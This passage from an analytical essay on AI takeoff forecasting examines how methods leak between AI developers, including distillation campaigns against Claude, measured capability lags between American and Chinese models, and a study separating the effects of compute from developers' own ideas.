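RAND's researchers expect security levels 4 and 5 to change how a company operates, and some measures might require government help. The isolated facilities for level 5 could take years to build and approve. Dean was more optimistic and thought American developers could get from one remaining spy to level 5 in three to six months, mostly with the help of superhuman AI. If construction and vetting can't go that fast, a developer that hasn't started this work before takeoff will leak methods throughout takeoff.

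A forecaster can't derive the leak rate from any of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately didn't estimate the damage from losing particular insights, and they leave developers to decide which ones to protect. A developer might aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. In the example, that choice would make a theft less likely but leave the monthly leak almost unchanged.

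### Distillation, a leak that anyone can buy

Companies disclosed much more in 2026 about distillation than about either kind of spying. The first large disclosure came in February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

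In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic's count was much higher. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

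| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The developers mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and "agentic" work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. Several also collected the reasoning that Claude produced before its answers, which can teach another model how to work through a problem. Anthropic says it achieved large gains in these areas in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

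Distillation resembles a steady leak much more than a theft of weights, because it continues for months and shifts to each new model the leader releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Unlike with a leak of methods, however, the follower learns to imitate what a finished model does and may learn little about how the leader trained it.

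Access to the leader's model can also directly speed up the follower's research. Anthropic found that Alibaba was using Claude to build the systems in which it trains its models and to study new model architectures. This is like running a stolen model, except that the work is done on American chips. A rival short of chips could therefore get some of the benefit of theft without supplying the computing power, at least until the leader closed its accounts.

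The evidence that all this happened is stronger than the evidence of how much it helped. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was at the core of Chinese companies' strategy and had significantly shortened their development times, but they didn't say by how many months. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which can't have contributed to the original R1 because OpenAI released it seven months later, in August 2025.

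*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, treats the companies' counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also warns that a narrowing gap doesn't prove distillation caused it, because Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes a former head of a SenseTime research institute who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven developers. It agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to the fraud and the lack of permission. For a forecaster, the amount of capability transferred matters more than the legal question, and a count of exchanges doesn't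 measure that amount.

A developer can limit distillation by not releasing a model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which weren't open to the public. Better safeguards may help too. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to models with weaker protection. But safeguards aren't always enough. The American agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

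A leader would keep much more of its lead during takeoff if it withheld its models. Suppose the 10% leak in the earlier example comes entirely from distillation, so the follower can copy only from models the leader has released. If the leader releases each model a month late, the final gap is 39 units instead of 35. If it releases nothing new once takeoff begins, the follower catches up with the last public model in less than two months and then has nothing to copy. The final gap is then 47.5 units, almost the same as with no leak. However, the leader would lose the income from selling its best models, and Christiano doubted that a company could afford that for long.

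## What measured lags between AI developers can show

Several organisations measure how far the followers' models trail the leading AI developer's, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. A forecaster can use such a figure as the starting lag. Nobody has measured how fast ideas leak between developers, and it is much harder to get that diffusion rate from the lag, because the lag depends on the follower's chips and its own research as well as its copying.

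### Four to eight months

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag on a given day by counting back to the last date when the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. The longest lag in its data is 14 months, from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

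Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so comparing open models with closed ones gives similar results. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison gives open models the benefit of the doubt by resampling the benchmark scores many times and counting an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag is then four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher. The gap in index points suggests a slightly longer lag of about seven months, since open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

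The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using some questions that aren't public. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February.

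The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed with CAISI about short cybersecurity tasks, but found that GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. The newest figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, cover two narrow fields, cybersecurity and reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Source | Follower | Period or date | Field | Lag behind the frontier |
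|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | General | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open models | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open models | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average (6 if stricter) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
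| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The measured lags don't show a clear trend. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in earlier tests to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's general estimate for open models rose from three months to four.

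Some testers publish scores without converting them into months. In September 2026, an index by the company Artificial Analysis gave 53 points each to the leading American models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 44 each to the leading open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, according to the newsletter The Code. The size of such a gap depends on the version of the index. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5, but by September, after the company had changed the tests, the two models were six points apart.

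### One model, many lags

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States varied widely after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of 6 to 12 months, but Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the release had cut the lag to perhaps 3–5 months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more and probably six, and added that each month now contained more progress. If so, the capability gap may not have shrunk even if the lag in months did.

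Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks whose results Moonshot published, and beat Fable 5 on 12. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never ran code of its own choosing on a target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

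DeepSeek V4 Pro would be only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek itself reported, rather than the eight months CAISI estimated. A developer can train its models to do well on particular public benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. Another bias makes open models look further behind than they are. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had some luck. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by chance.

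Gaps in scores can also look small when the tests are too easy. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford's AI Index. That spring, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90% on a well-known science test, but 78% and 44% on a private programming test. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high as DeepSeek's.

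The date of a measurement matters too, because progress comes in jumps. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a composite by the research firm SemiAnalysis. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, which DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months after that release. That figure could describe the lag in September 2024, when OpenAI took the lead, or in January 2025, when DeepSeek caught up. A forecaster who wants to know how long today's leader will stay ahead needs the forward-looking lag, which nobody can observe until a follower catches up.

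Release dates also don't reflect when developers start using models internally, which is when those models would begin to speed up research during takeoff. Suppose a leader keeps each new model to itself for three months and a follower for one. If the follower's public models are six months behind, its internal ones are eight months behind. If the leader then stops releasing models, the public lag shrinks even though the follower is no closer to the leader's best model.

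### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

A lag would reveal more about leakage if researchers could separate the effects of chips and ideas. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to do this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In simplified notation, their equation is:

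ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + shared progress + secret sauce + remainder

Here y is the model's score. Shared progress is how much models from all developers gained between periods at the same compute. Secret sauce is a developer's average advantage at the same compute and in the same period. The remainder covers everything specific to one model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to y, so the other terms can be converted into compute. Shared progress had added 0.69 by the last period, the same gain as from using 7.5 times the compute.

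At the frontier, compute mattered far more than ideas. The best-scoring model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, which added 2.9 to the left-hand side of the equation. Shared progress added 0.7 and secret sauce added 0.3. The total rose by only 2.5 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which partly offset these gains. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last.

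Ideas mattered more for small models trained with little compute. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, with shared progress and secret sauce contributing about equally. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to keep the lead without better access to compute.

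If they are right, a leader's secrets are worth less than Aschenbrenner thought. But the 5,000-fold figure probably overstates the growth in frontier compute. Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 26 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Measured from GPT-4 instead, compute grew about 190-fold. That is still much more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, but it leaves a larger role for ideas.

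The estimates of secret sauce are also least certain for the developers that matter most here. OpenAI's advantage over small developers is estimated at 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so it could be zero. The compute figures for large closed models are estimates made by outsiders, although the main pattern holds without them.

The decomposition doesn't measure leakage either. Its periods last nine to twelve months, so an idea that reaches everyone within four months counts mostly as shared progress. An idea that only one rival copies counts as that rival's secret sauce. So does learning from a "teacher" model, even one that belongs to another developer. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the efficient small model in the 50-fold comparison, by shrinking one of its own larger models and training the result to imitate the original. The study counts the compute for the small model but not for its teacher.

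The estimate of shared progress is almost the same for the third period as for the second, which ended in June 2024. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they lacked data on the compute used for that work. The estimate for the third period therefore omits the most important idea to spread during it, so the similar estimates may not necessarily mean that developers had become better at keeping secrets.

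### Chips or copying

The same lag can come from very different amounts of copying, which is why Gan also needed a guess about China's catch-up time. A forecaster without that guess could estimate copying from the gap in compute instead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that stayed six months behind would be copying about 55% of its progress. With Parrack's smaller estimate of the compute gap, the share would be about a quarter.

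Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed fairly constant because the compute gap hasn't changed much, but it lacks good data on companies' total compute. It doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold compute gap, since ideas flow both ways. Leading companies also read what open developers publish and hire from them. Leakage that speeds up both sides equally wouldn't show up in the lag, although it would make takeoff happen sooner.

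A single model's lag can have more than one explanation, as Kimi K3 shows. In July a White House adviser said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Fable 5, but experts questioned this, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to learn from it. Moonshot says its own architectural changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. Both explanations could be partly true, and Kimi K3's lag would be the same whichever contributed more.

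### Looking for a natural experiment

If copying suddenly stopped, the lag would grow at different rates under these explanations. Suppose the leader keeps a steady pace and the follower starts six months behind. After six months without copying, a follower that had copied 80% of its progress would be almost 11 months behind, while one that had copied 25% would be 7.5 months behind. Researchers could probably detect the first increase, of almost five months, with today's measurements. They might miss the second, of 1.5 months, because two estimates for the same model can differ by several months.

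Nothing this clean has happened, but leading developers did stop publishing most of their methods. China's lag afterwards reached 14 months in May 2024 but was down to about eight months in December 2025, when the best Chinese model still hadn't passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April. This suggests that followers can do without the leaders' papers, but they may still have relied on other leakage, since distillation was growing at the same time and Meta and several Chinese developers were still releasing open models.

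Two cases in which the leader disclosed little come closer to an experiment. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once someone had shown it was possible. Keeping a method secret may therefore gain a leader only months if rivals can see the result. There is no matching case in which the leader published everything, so it's unclear how much of the delay was due to secrecy.

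Another possible test is to compare fields that differ in how much followers can copy. American companies restrict what their models will say about hacking, so distillation should help less there, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's weak results. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and only four months behind in cybersecurity, where that explanation predicts a longer lag. Epoch AI later found almost the same lag in cybersecurity as in furniture assembly, although companies don't restrict what their models say about furniture.

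Two models that appeared in April 2026 may offer a better comparison. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5. In CAISI's tests of exploit development, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. If followers match GPT-5.5 quickly but take much longer to match Mythos Preview, access to a model's outputs probably helps them catch up. This evidence would be indirect, because Mythos Preview is also harder to match and followers could learn some of the same skills from GPT-5.5. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is an even weaker test, because it is short and Anthropic's American competitors kept working.

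How followers respond when the leader speeds up could help identify the right form of the copying equation. In the earlier example of four such equations, the follower starts 8.3 months behind. If the leader's growth rate doubles and the follower's ability to copy stays the same, the lag two years later would be 6.6 months in the share-of-gap form, 8.1 in the log-linear form, 8.3 with a fixed lag and 10.8 in the logistic form. These differences are about as large as the disagreements between today's testers. Full automation of research could increase the leader's growth rate much more and make the equations' predictions diverge within months, but all the lags measured so far predate it.
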